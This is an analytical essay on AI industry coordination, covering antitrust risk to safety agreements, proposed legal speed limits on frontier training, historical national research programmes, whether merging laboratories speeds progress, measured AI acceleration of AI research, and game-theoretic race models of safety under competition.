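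American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two laboratories that share a test for biological risks are unlikely to have much legal trouble, because the test doesn't reduce what they offer. An agreement to release better models later looks more like a cartel, whose members produce less so that they can charge more. Felstead lists restrictions on output among the main legal risks, along with price fixing, division of markets and the exchange of commercially sensitive information. Good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had argued its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

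Within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

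According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it would be dangerous to leave AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. People who want strict safety rules could easily accept that argument.

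On the public facts the case looks weak, since praising an essay is very different from agreeing on a timetable. But a company's lawyers may advise against a meeting even if they don't expect to lose, and Felstead thinks the mere possibility of a case may deter useful cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in 2024.

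Felstead would like Congress or the regulators to say clearly which kinds of safety work are legal, perhaps by copying existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks about pace or "at least enable" them. Any such permission would have to be narrow, because executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices.

### A speed limit set by law

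A law avoids most of this problem, because the government sets the pace and each company only has to obey. In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader control of the pace at the frontier. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in most areas.

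Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model that advanced the frontier would have to wait before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei suggests that the law set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow longer. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei considers the delay a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

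Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He imagines, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. So Häggström is right about Anthropic's own commitment, but his criticism has less force against the proposed law.

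The law would also need a good definition of a model that "advances the frontier". Without one, a company could make a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger the waiting period. The law would have to let somebody check what the new model was doing during that period, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. American legislation would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

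Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. A rule written by the leading company could well keep the others behind. The waiting period is poorly suited to that purpose, because it would slow the leader and give its followers time to catch up. Expensive audits would hold back a small competitor more effectively, so the audit requirements deserve more suspicion.

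Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it is mildly encouraging for Bostrom's model, in which public shareholders would have to tolerate caution. Altman seems less sure that they would. He said in September that OpenAI would put off its own stock market listing until it could make confident decisions about safety.

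### The Genesis Mission and public partnerships

A government can also coordinate money and computing power without taking over any frontier training. The economist Sebastien Laye recommends this in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), named after the American partnership with drug companies that helped produce Covid-19 vaccines within a year. Laye wants the government to set targets and tests, fund some ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect the laboratories from spies. His target is an AI researcher that could do ten years' work in one, and he is certain that the right coordination would produce it within a year.

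Laye gives little reason for that certainty. He also makes automated AI research the goal of his plan, while Amodei wants to slow it down. Centralising funding would, if anything, speed up the race.

The Genesis Mission is the largest American effort of this general kind, though it aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, not to build AGI. More than a dozen federal agencies now take part. The mission works much more like a research-funding agency with a shared computing platform than like the Manhattan Project, to which the White House compared it at its launch in November 2025.

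Many different organisations lead the 297 projects of its first year. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company, is building a computer simulation of its experimental fusion device. Fermilab, a national laboratory, is using AI to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. In October, the Department of Energy awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million each. The $159 million would cover about a day and a half of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure.

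Companies are involved at nearly every level. One call for proposals, worth $293 million, required large teams to include a private partner. Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations in the 278 team awards announced over the summer. Eleven companies have also promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The companies set the prices of their own products, so these gifts probably cost them less than $2.4 billion. The gifts could also leave scientists dependent on particular suppliers when the free credits run out.

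The mission does not control the dangerous stage of AI development. Its head, Darío Gil, could cancel a fusion project but not a training run at OpenAI or Anthropic. The mission is therefore a useful example of how a central platform can serve many independent groups, but it does not show whether a government can make AI companies slow down.

The main criticism of its funding is that the money may come from other science, though Gil disputed this in an interview with Zhang. If a grant for an AI project replaces one for an ordinary chemistry experiment, the project adds to the productivity of science only if it discovers more than the chemists would have with the same money.

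## Does pooling effort make progress faster?

People who want to merge the laboratories and those who want to keep them apart each expect their own arrangement to reach a given capability first. A merged laboratory could run bigger experiments and would avoid repeating the same failures, while separate laboratories would probably try more ideas. Simple arithmetic can roughly estimate the size of each effect, but it relies on assumptions that nobody has tested properly.

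### The arithmetic of merging

Suppose three laboratories have equal compute, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. If they merged, the new laboratory would work √3, or about 1.7, times as fast as each did alone. Research that would have taken one of them two years would take about 14 months.

Suppose nobody knows how to solve a problem, and each approach has an independent 30% chance of working. If three laboratories each try a different approach, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so there is about a 66% chance that at least one succeeds.

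These two effects can work against each other. If one laboratory takes a year to test an approach, three separate laboratories, each testing a different approach, would all finish in 12 months. A merged laboratory that tested the same three approaches one after another would finish a test roughly every seven months, so it would get its first result sooner but take about 21 months to test all three.

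| Time since the start | Chance that one of the separate laboratories has succeeded | Chance that the merged laboratory has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0% | 30% |
| 12 months | 66% | 30% |
| 14 months | 66% | 51% |
| 21 months | 66% | 66% |

When somebody succeeds, the separate laboratories take 12 months on average and the merged one takes 12.2, so on these numbers a country's choice between them hardly matters. The merged laboratory does better if its leaders can guess which approach to try first, while the separate ones do better if their leaders can't and the deadline is a year away.

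The square root is only a convenient choice. If the pace of research grew with compute to the power 0.3, the merger would make research 1.4 times as fast, and with a power of 0.8 it would be 2.4 times as fast. Pooling the researchers might also help, but the extra managers and meetings might slow the work. Forethought doesn't estimate by how much.

There is a more basic problem with the calculation. It compares the merged laboratory with one laboratory that learns nothing from its rivals, and real rivals learn a lot from each other through papers, distillation and staff who change jobs. If each of the three picked up half of what the other two discovered, it would be roughly as well off as if it had twice its own compute. Merging would then speed it up by √(3/2), or 22%, instead of 73%. So the gain depends heavily on how much already leaks. (Some experiments are too big for any one laboratory,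 and leaks don't help with those.)

The 66% figure for separate laboratories is also too high, because those with similar methods tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole field lacks some essential idea, in which case every attempt fails, and that otherwise each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success. One attempt still succeeds 30% of the time, but at least one of three attempts succeeds only 47% of the time.

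Finally, nothing forces a merged laboratory to try one approach at a time.

### Several methods inside one programme

The American atomic bomb programme was a single programme that ran its main approaches in parallel. Before the Army took over, it was funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency that ran much of America's wartime research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD pursued three ways to separate the useful kind of uranium and two ways to make plutonium. In May 1942 these were "five horses running neck and neck", in the words of OSRD's historian, James Phinney Baxter. The scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five before anybody had shown that any of them would work at scale. OSRD dropped one method by the spring of 1943 and another soon after, which left the Army with three.

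The Manhattan Project also needed a backup method for the bomb itself. Its laboratory at Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its physicists realised that plutonium from the project's reactors would start reacting too early and blow the pieces apart. A small group had been working since 1943 on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The laboratory reorganised around implosion and tested a bomb in July 1945. If the project had backed only the gun, it would have had no way to use its plutonium.

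The Manhattan Project's leaders long overlooked a method of enriching uranium that the physicist Philip Abelson had developed for the Navy, outside the project. The Army adopted it only in 1944. Kenneth Nichols, who managed the project's plants, later estimated that it brought the uranium bomb forward by about a week.

Running methods in parallel is expensive because the organisers pay for work they know they will mostly scrap. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, suggest that this approach is most worthwhile when speed is very important and the solution is very uncertain. OSRD had an almost unlimited budget and a war to win, whereas a peacetime programme would have to justify the cost of four abandoned plants to a legislature.

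Pursuing two methods in parallel can also slow one of them down. OSRD's medical committee supported research on synthetic penicillin while companies learned to grow the natural drug from mould. Some scientists promised a synthetic version within months but failed to deliver it. Production from mould succeeded, and American output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Yet the companies may have been slower to build their plants because a synthetic drug could have made the plants worthless.

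### Radar and the Moon

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is in some ways a better model for AI development than the Manhattan Project, because it improved a technology step by step and kept delivering useful versions. It opened on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists and was testing radar from MIT's roofs by January 1941. It grew to about 4,000 people, most of them in one building, and supported more than 100 different radar systems. Manufacturers sent their engineers to the laboratory to learn how to build the sets.

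OSRD's leaders rejected a suggestion to divide the laboratory among several universities because they thought this would make it less efficient and complicate security. The parts of a radar set have to work together, so the people who design them need to talk constantly. But OSRD moved the work on jamming enemy radar to Harvard, where about 800 people eventually worked on it. It also spread its search for malaria drugs across many firms and universities, which tested over 14,000 compounds. Gross and Sampat conclude that it makes sense to concentrate work when its parts depend on each other and to spread it when they don't. By that rule, a large training run belongs in one organisation, but the many small experiments that precede it could be done almost anywhere.

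The laboratory's radar also depended on the cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful short radio waves, which British scientists had invented and brought to America in 1940. The Radiation Laboratory is therefore strong evidence that a big central team can develop a breakthrough quickly, but we can infer little from it about whether such a team would have made the breakthrough.

Apollo was larger than either. President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, although a fire that killed three astronauts had stopped crewed flights for more than a year and a half. NASA directed the programme while contractors built most of the equipment. NASA compared on paper several ways to reach the Moon and chose one in 1962. In the chosen plan, a small lander separates from the main ship in lunar orbit. The engineer John Houbolt had argued persistently for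 this plan, bypassing his superiors to write to a senior NASA official. He had to persuade NASA because it was the only customer, whereas he could have taken the idea elsewhere if several organisations had been competing.

The Soviet Union ran its Moon effort more like a market than the United States did. The rocket designers Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei led rival bureaux with separate lunar projects, and the country's best-known engine designer refused to build the engines that Korolev wanted. Central management may explain part of the American lead, but nobody can say how much, because the Soviet government also spent less money and committed itself to a landing only in 1964.

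### Two programmes that tried to build machine intelligence

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, translate and converse. A central institute in Tokyo borrowed researchers from the big electronics companies. At the start it chose one approach, logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, and it designed special machines to do this quickly. The last prototypes used hundreds of processors and roughly reached the lower end of the target speed. They were of little use, because ordinary computers had become cheap and fast in the meantime and written rules had turned out to handle language and vision poorly. In 1992 the ministry offered to give the software away.

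DARPA, the American defence research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. It planned the work in layers, with better chips leading to better computers, which would run the improved vision, speech and reasoning software that the three applications needed. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), the layers advanced at different speeds and never came together as planned. The vehicle could follow roads slowly by the time DARPA cancelled it. Some of the hardware and software proved useful, but the programme didn't produce machine intelligence.

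| Programme | Organisation | Approximate cost at the time | People at the peak | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Army command over universities and industrial contractors | $2 billion | 130,000 | Three years to the first test |
| Radiation Laboratory | One laboratory, with companies making most of the sets | Most of MIT's $117 million in OSRD contracts | 4,000 | First test sets in months; five years in all |
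| Apollo | NASA, with about 20,000 firms and universities | $25 billion | 400,000 | Eight years to the first landing |
| Fifth Generation | One institute, with researchers on loan from companies | $400 million | About 100 at the institute | Ten years; missed its wider aims |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA contracts with universities and companies | $1 billion | Spread over many contractors | Ten years; missed its main aim |

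People often give three explanations for these results: a clear goal, settled science and a single customer. Gross and Sampat accept David Mowery and colleagues' earlier argument that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one technical goal and one government customer, whereas climate research has to serve many users with different needs.

The state of the science best fits the cases. In 1942 physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb would need, even though they had not yet produced a chain reaction, whereas in 1982 nobody could calculate how many logical inferences a second a computer would need to understand Japanese. Having a single customer doesn't explain much, because Strategic Computing worked for the American military, as the Manhattan Project did, and still failed. A clear goal isn't enough either, since the Fifth Generation approached its numerical target without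 succeeding. Strategic Computing also paid for several rival computer designs, but variety helps little when each approach is very unlikely to work. If three approaches each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one works is only about 3%.

Five cases are very few, and it's easy to call a science settled after its project has succeeded. Both AI programmes also cost less than a tenth as much as the Manhattan Project, after inflation. The neural networks that eventually worked need far more computing power than anyone had in the 1980s, so perhaps no organisation could have succeeded then.

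Today's developers are in a better position than DARPA was because they can forecast quite accurately how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors at predicting text. Marin's forecast, for example, was accurate to within 1%. But developers can't forecast which of those improvements will add up to AGI, and they have no agreed test for it. A single programme would therefore be well suited to training a model a hundred times larger than today's, but much less obviously suited to finding new ideas.

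### Do small teams have the new ideas?

Research on scientific teams seems to support this division of labour. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. For each one they counted later works of three kinds: those that cite it but none of its sources (*a*), those that cite both it and its sources (*b*), and those that cite only its sources (*c*). Their measure of disruption is

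D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

If ten later papers cite only the new work, four cite both the new work and its sources, and six cite only the sources, D is (10 − 4) / 20, or 0.3. A high score suggests that people now start from the new work instead of going back to its sources. Scores fell steadily as teams grew, dropping about 70 percentile points between papers with one author and papers with 50.

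Critics have since found problems with the measure. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, so a later paper that cites a given paper is more likely to cite one of that paper's sources too, which lowers D even if science hasn't changed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) corrected for this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and found only a very small link between team size and disruption. The link turned positive for teams of eight or more.

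Even the original result would be only a weak reason for a government to keep companies separate rather than combine them into one programme, because a team of authors is much smaller than a company. A large organisation can contain hundreds of small teams. Eight people at Google, for example, wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. The study is a decent reason for a large programme to let small groups follow their own ideas.

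### What a national project could train

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates the largest training run that a government could pay for. At the height of Apollo, NASA's whole budget was about 0.8% of American national income, twice the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. The same 0.8% would now be about $244 billion a year. Spending that much each year for three years could pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is nearly 6,000 times the estimate for GPT-4 (Epoch AI rounds it up to 10,000) and 240 times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks such a run would happen about two years earlier than it otherwise would.

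Two years is a long time in AI, but companies are already scaling up without a national project. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older forecast, calculates that the data-centre sites already under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure would be about a sixth of the budget for such a national project. As companies' own budgets grew, government money would save less time.

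Merging the existing companies would be cheaper but would speed up progress less. The five leading American developers together had about 3.6 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so under the square-root rule their merged laboratory would be about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI alone. This estimate does not account for what OpenAI already learns from the others.

The closest thing to a test came in April 2023, when Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had separate leaders, cultures and projects. The merged laboratory released the first Gemini model that December. It stayed behind OpenAI for more than another year, led many rankings in late 2025 with Gemini 3, and was in third place in November 2026. The merger may well have helped. But Google, alarmed by ChatGPT, also gave AI much more money and attention at the same time, and nobody knows what the two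 groups would have done with that money separately.

Anthropic's history suggests the opposite. Its founders left OpenAI, so one laboratory became two, and by November 2026 the smaller one had the top-ranked model, although it had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. The founders brought years of experience from OpenAI, which is another way that knowledge spreads between rivals. Neither case is strong evidence, but together they suggest that progress also depends a lot on factors other than compute and the number of laboratories, including how well the laboratories are run.

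### How fast AI is moving now

Any merger today would interrupt an industry that is already moving very fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours now.

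The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, so the real pace of progress could change while the doubling time stays steady.

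Measures of AI capability are lower for messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's tests with AI companies' internal figures. The extrapolated time horizon at an 80% success rate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

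All of these figures describe several competing companies with rapidly growing compute and increasing help from AI. They make it hard to believe that rivalry is greatly slowing AI progress, but they can't show that a merged programme would have been slower.

### When AI does the research

For most of the history of AI, a laboratory needed scarce experts as well as chips. As AI systems take over the experts' work, laboratories can use more chips in place of experts.

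Suppose the pace of research is proportional to compute to the power 0.5 multiplied by the number of researchers to the power 0.3. A company that triples its compute but can't hire more researchers then works about 1.7 times as fast (3⁰·⁵). If AI systems do all the research, tripling compute also triples the number of researchers, and the company works about 2.4 times as fast (3⁰·⁸). Automation would therefore make a large owner of compute more dominant and make pooling compute more attractive.

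Some AI researchers already use as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $6 million a person, or more than $57 million a year for a ten-person team like Marin's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rough guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies apply about 10,000 times as much compute to their AI systems as outsiders can.

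In September OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher worked, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this counts running time, whether or not the agents discover anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many bottlenecks. Udinmwen reports that by November the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

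The most thorough outside study of AI's effect on a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, computing and staff data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

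So AI may have sped up Anthropic about as much as a merger of five companies would speed up OpenAI under the square-root rule. The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other laboratories' models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the released models could argue for one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration. The unreleased models make the case for acceleration much stronger.

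METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year.

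A shortage of good judgement could prevent this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. If people still have to choose the research directions, a laboratory with ten times the chips will quickly run out of good experiments to give its agents.

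A general speed-up also wouldn't lengthen the leader's lead in months. Say a follower is six months behind, and each company's pace doubles when it reaches a certain level. In the six months before the follower gets there, the leader does research that would have taken a year at the old pace, but the follower will still reach each later level six months after the leader. The lead in months grows only if the leader speeds up more than the follower does, for example because it owns more chips. Even a constant six-month lead would matter more, though, because much more could happen in that time.

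Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its rivals would progress faster with its knowledge, and compute alone can't make up the difference. Secrecy would then be slowing progress, and either a merger or publication would remove part of the delay.

### Large insights or many small ones

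In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might depend on a few deep insights, and that a small team that found them could build an AI that improved its own design. Each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next, and the gains would stay inside that project, perhaps until nobody could catch up.

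Hanson argued that most innovation comes from many small improvements by different people, who sell, copy and combine them. He thought it unlikely that one team would be so far ahead in all of these improvements at once that it could ignore everyone else's. He expected AI to speed up the whole economy, with gains spread among many firms.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has been clearly right so far. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why developers needed so much less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to train an equally good model. The switch to the transformer accounted for most of the gain they could explain, which supports Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few large insights. But the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, so a team in a basement would have seen only a modest benefit. Google also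 published the transformer, so it didn't stay inside one project. Leading companies remain only months apart, as Hanson would have expected. METR's findings at Anthropic are the first good evidence of the feedback Yudkowsky described, but the effect is a factor of two, far from the sudden takeover he feared.

Their disagreement affects how much laboratories would gain from merging. Suppose there are 100 useful small improvements to be found, and three laboratories have each independently found 40. Together they would have about 78, so a merger would immediately give each laboratory nearly twice as many. This large gain follows from Hanson's picture of innovation, even though he expects rivals to do well by trading and copying. If AI instead depends on one missing insight, the laboratories would have little to share, and progress would depend on how many people are free to look for it.

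### How to find out

A good test would measure how much the laboratories repeat each other's work and how long their discoveries take to spread. METR has shown that a company will let outsiders study confidential research data. An evaluator with the same access to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could compare their experiments, count the failed ones that two or three of them ran, and record when each discovered the same technique. It could publish the totals without revealing the techniques.

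The companies' records could also replace the guess about the square root with an estimate. Anthropic's rental of Musk's data centres quickly gave it a lot of extra compute. If its researchers dated their discoveries before and after each new cluster came into use, somebody could estimate how much the extra chips helped, though they would have to separate that from the effect of better AI agents.

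A government could run an experiment. The Genesis Mission already funds hundreds of projects, so the Department of Energy could choose a set of problems with checkable answers and randomly assign some to one large team and the rest to several small teams with the same total budget. Scientific problems differ from frontier training runs, but the results would still be better evidence than comparisons with the Manhattan Project.

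Evidence on how much laboratories' discoveries leak to their rivals would probably change the most minds. Under the square-root rule, merging three equal laboratories would make research 58% faster if each currently learns a tenth of what its rivals discover, but only 7% faster if each learns four-fifths.

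## Does rivalry reduce safety? Models and an experiment

If merging the laboratories would save only a little time, the case for a merger has to rest mainly on safety. One argument is that rivals skimp on precautions to finish first. Researchers have turned this argument into mathematical models in which each developer makes the choice that suits it best, given what the others do. An outcome in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice is called a Nash equilibrium. The models help identify the conditions under which rivalry would make AI more dangerous, though they can't measure how dangerous AI is.

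### The first race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

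Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds danger in the races that the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. So if two teams take half of all possible precautions, four teams will take a quarter.

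The danger also depends on what the teams know about each other. If they all know everybody's capability, the most capable team wins, and it needs to take only enough risk to discourage the runner-up. Its precautions equal its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it takes 30% of full precautions and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

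| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can instead reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and when there are many teams, the winner is unlikely to be weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

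The finding that knowledge of capabilities is dangerous depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes instead that a better score only improves a country's odds of winning. In this model, two countries compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically if they learn that they are close. The first effect is usually larger, so countries are safer if they know each other's capabilities, except when a small lead almost guarantees winning.

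Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that if the loser's AI could cause one too, and the danger was high enough, the only equilibrium would be for both sides to pause. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows, because precautions then benefit everyone and each country leaves more of them to the other. In the essay, both sides can stop, whereas the countries in this model can only choose how carefully to race, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether stopping is realistic.

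### When extra resources make a race safer

Teams in the 2013 model choose how careful to be but have no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, together they spend more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

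There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms, they expect to gain from it. Suppose, for illustration, that two firms are racing and that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. A catastrophe would cost each firm 100, and otherwise the winner gains 100. With an equal chance of winning, each firm expects 0.4 × ½ × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −40. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out while its rival continued would expect −60, because it would face the same danger with no chance of winning. Firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda says in the Harris School of Public Policy's *New research finds competition can make race artificial general intelligence less* (2026).

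This could explain why some company leaders call for regulation while spending billions on AI. A rule that binds everyone would bring each firm from −40 back to zero, which no firm can do alone.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the industry has fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted chips could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in one with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project, can sometimes help. To use these results, an official would need to know whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, which isn't obvious with three leading companies and several followers.

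An earlier model, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), counts against Anthropic's hope that one careful company can make the others more careful. Developers choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology, then use it to compete with each other. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful. In every equilibrium where developers don't choose at random, they all end up with the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others do. They may accept a serious risk of catastrophe even when winning matters far less to them than avoiding being wiped out.

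### How much danger a month of delay must remove

None of these models gives a length of time, but the economist Li Gan does in a working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. A larger share brings the laboratory to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research.

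Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H. The chance of a catastrophe during the period is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance. V, the value of a month, is the amount by which H falls when every laboratory takes one month longer. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of laboratories | 3 |
| r | Discount rate: how much value a laboratory loses by waiting a month | 0.25% |
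| B | What each laboratory's business is worth if there is no catastrophe | Any amount |
| Π | Extra prize for the laboratory that wins commercial leadership | 3 × B |
| κ | Contest sensitivity: a month's head start multiplies the odds against a rival by exp(κ) | 0.075 |

When κ is 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the market by about 2.5. That is a big advantage, but a later arrival still has a good chance of winning.

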